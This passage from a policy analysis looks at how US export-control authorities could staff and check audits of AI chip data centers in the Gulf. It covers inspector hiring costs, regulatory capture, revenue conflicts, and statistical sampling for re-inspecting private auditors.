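### Can the government hire the right people?

A full security audit needs specialists in networks, hardware and corporate ownership. Ordinary federal salaries stop just below $200,000 a year, and an AI company can easily offer them more. The government already employs some of these specialists. The Energy Department's laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and their staff include engineers with security clearances who could join inspections for a few weeks a year.

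The number of people needed is large but not absurd. For a million chips at 140 sites, the earlier estimate was 840 location checks and 140 full audits a year:

| Work | Working days for each | Total working days | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 location checks | 8 (two people, four days) | 6,720 | 31 |
| 140 full audits | 100 (four people, five weeks) | 14,000 | 64 |
| Total | | 20,720 | 94 |

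This assumes 220 working days a year. At $450,000 per position, the 94 officials would cost about $42 million, compared with $36.4 million for private auditors doing the same work, so cost is not a strong reason to prefer either. Hiring is a bigger obstacle, because 94 inspectors would take up a quarter of the 370 new enforcement positions that BIS has requested, and BIS also has to investigate every other kind of export violation. BIS's planning is also a concern, because GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan and couldn't show how it had calculated its staffing requests.

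### Capture and the government's own interest

Economists say an industry has captured its regulator when officials put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. This can happen without bribes, because officials spend their days with the companies and may want jobs there. An inspector in the Gulf could double or triple a federal salary by joining an operator. Moving inspectors regularly, as the NRC does, makes close relationships less likely. Barring inspectors for perhaps two years from working for any operator they have inspected would make job offers less tempting.

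BIS's own interest in the exports is harder to deal with. In its annual report, BIS says it played an important role in negotiating the chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and counts them among its 2025 achievements. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, calls for exporting America's "full AI technology stack" to its allies. A BIS inspector who found Chinese customers in a Gulf data center would be reporting the failure of a deal the agency had helped to make.

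The Defense Department complained to GAO about seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the reviewing agencies had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. That may well be true, but BIS hadn't consulted the other agencies first.

The government also takes a share of some chip sales. In 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell certain chips to China if the government got part of the revenue, first 15 percent for the H20 and later 25 percent for the faster H200. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips roughly comparable to the H200 that enter the United States before going abroad. The chips have to enter the country for lab tests that BIS requires. At an assumed price of $30,000, the government would collect $7,500 per chip.

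The January tariff covered a narrow range of chips that excluded the GB300s approved for the Gulf, so it gives the government no direct reason to ignore violations there. A similar charge on Gulf sales would give it one. Inspectors wouldn't receive any of the money, which goes to the Treasury, but the officials who decide whether to revoke an operator's approval might hear from colleagues that revoking it would reduce revenue.

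Fines create the opposite incentive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through penalties, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is plausible, since BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, more than its whole budget for 2026. But one case, against the software company Cadence, produced $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. An agency that has to cover its costs with fines would look for rich American exporters and might neglect a foreign operator with no US assets.

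The Defense and Energy Departments help decide which data centers enter the validated end user program, and they have less reason than Commerce to care about sales. Joint inspection teams that report to all three departments at once would make it harder for Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to suppress a finding. The teams wouldn't help much if the White House wanted to protect a deal.

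### Re-inspecting a sample of private audits

BIS could leave most audits to private firms and have officials repeat some of them. The number depends on how many bad audits BIS is willing to miss. Suppose one in ten of a firm's clean reports is wrong, and officials who repeat an audit have an 80 percent chance of noticing. Each randomly chosen re-inspection then has an 8 percent chance of exposing a wrong report. The chance of finding nothing in *n* re-inspections is 0.92ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at 36:

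| Share of the firm's clean reports that are wrong | Re-inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 5% | 74 |
| 2% | 186 |

These numbers apply to each firm separately. If three firms shared the work equally, each would do 280 location checks and about 47 full audits a year. Repeating a fifth of the location checks would give officials 56 per firm, more than enough to expose a firm that gets one in ten wrong. Repeating a fifth of the full audits would give them only about nine per firm, so they would have a 53 percent chance of catching such a firm in the first year and would need four years to reach 95 percent.

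Officials could avoid this problem by repeating only the part of a full audit that depends most on judgment. Repeating 28 full audits would take 2,800 working days. In the same time, officials could recheck the ownership and computing records of the riskiest customers at all 140 sites, if each site took 20 days. Together with the repeated location checks, this would require about 19 officials instead of 94. If they identified half of the customers that an auditor had wrongly cleared, the chance of exposure would be 50 percent within a year. In the running example, a loss of about $5 million would then be enough to deter the auditor from staying silent.

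Some visits should be random and others based on intelligence. The Gujarat result is a good argument for letting inspectors act on suspicion, but if they visited only suspicious sites, any operator they visited would know that BIS suspected it. Random visits prevent operators from drawing that conclusion. They also let BIS compare audit firms fairly, because visits to suspicious sites alone would make any firm that audits risky operators look bad.

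The criteria of Stein and colleagues suggest dividing the work by task, with officials checking ownership and remote use at every data center. The officials could use intelligence on every customer, but nobody would check the officials' work. Alternatively, officials and the company could take turns. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the safety certificates for finished aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. If Boeing finds fewer problems in its weeks than the FAA does, Boeing may be missing some. This comparison works for a factory with a steady output of similar aircraft, but it would take far too long for most data centers, which would have one full audit a year.

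Re-inspection by officials helps because two groups with different interests examine the same site. The private auditor may want to please the operator, and BIS may want to protect a deal, but each knows that the other has seen the records. For this to restrain BIS as well as the auditor, the auditor's original report must go to someone outside the bureau, such as the Defense Department or the inspector general, before officials decide how to respond.
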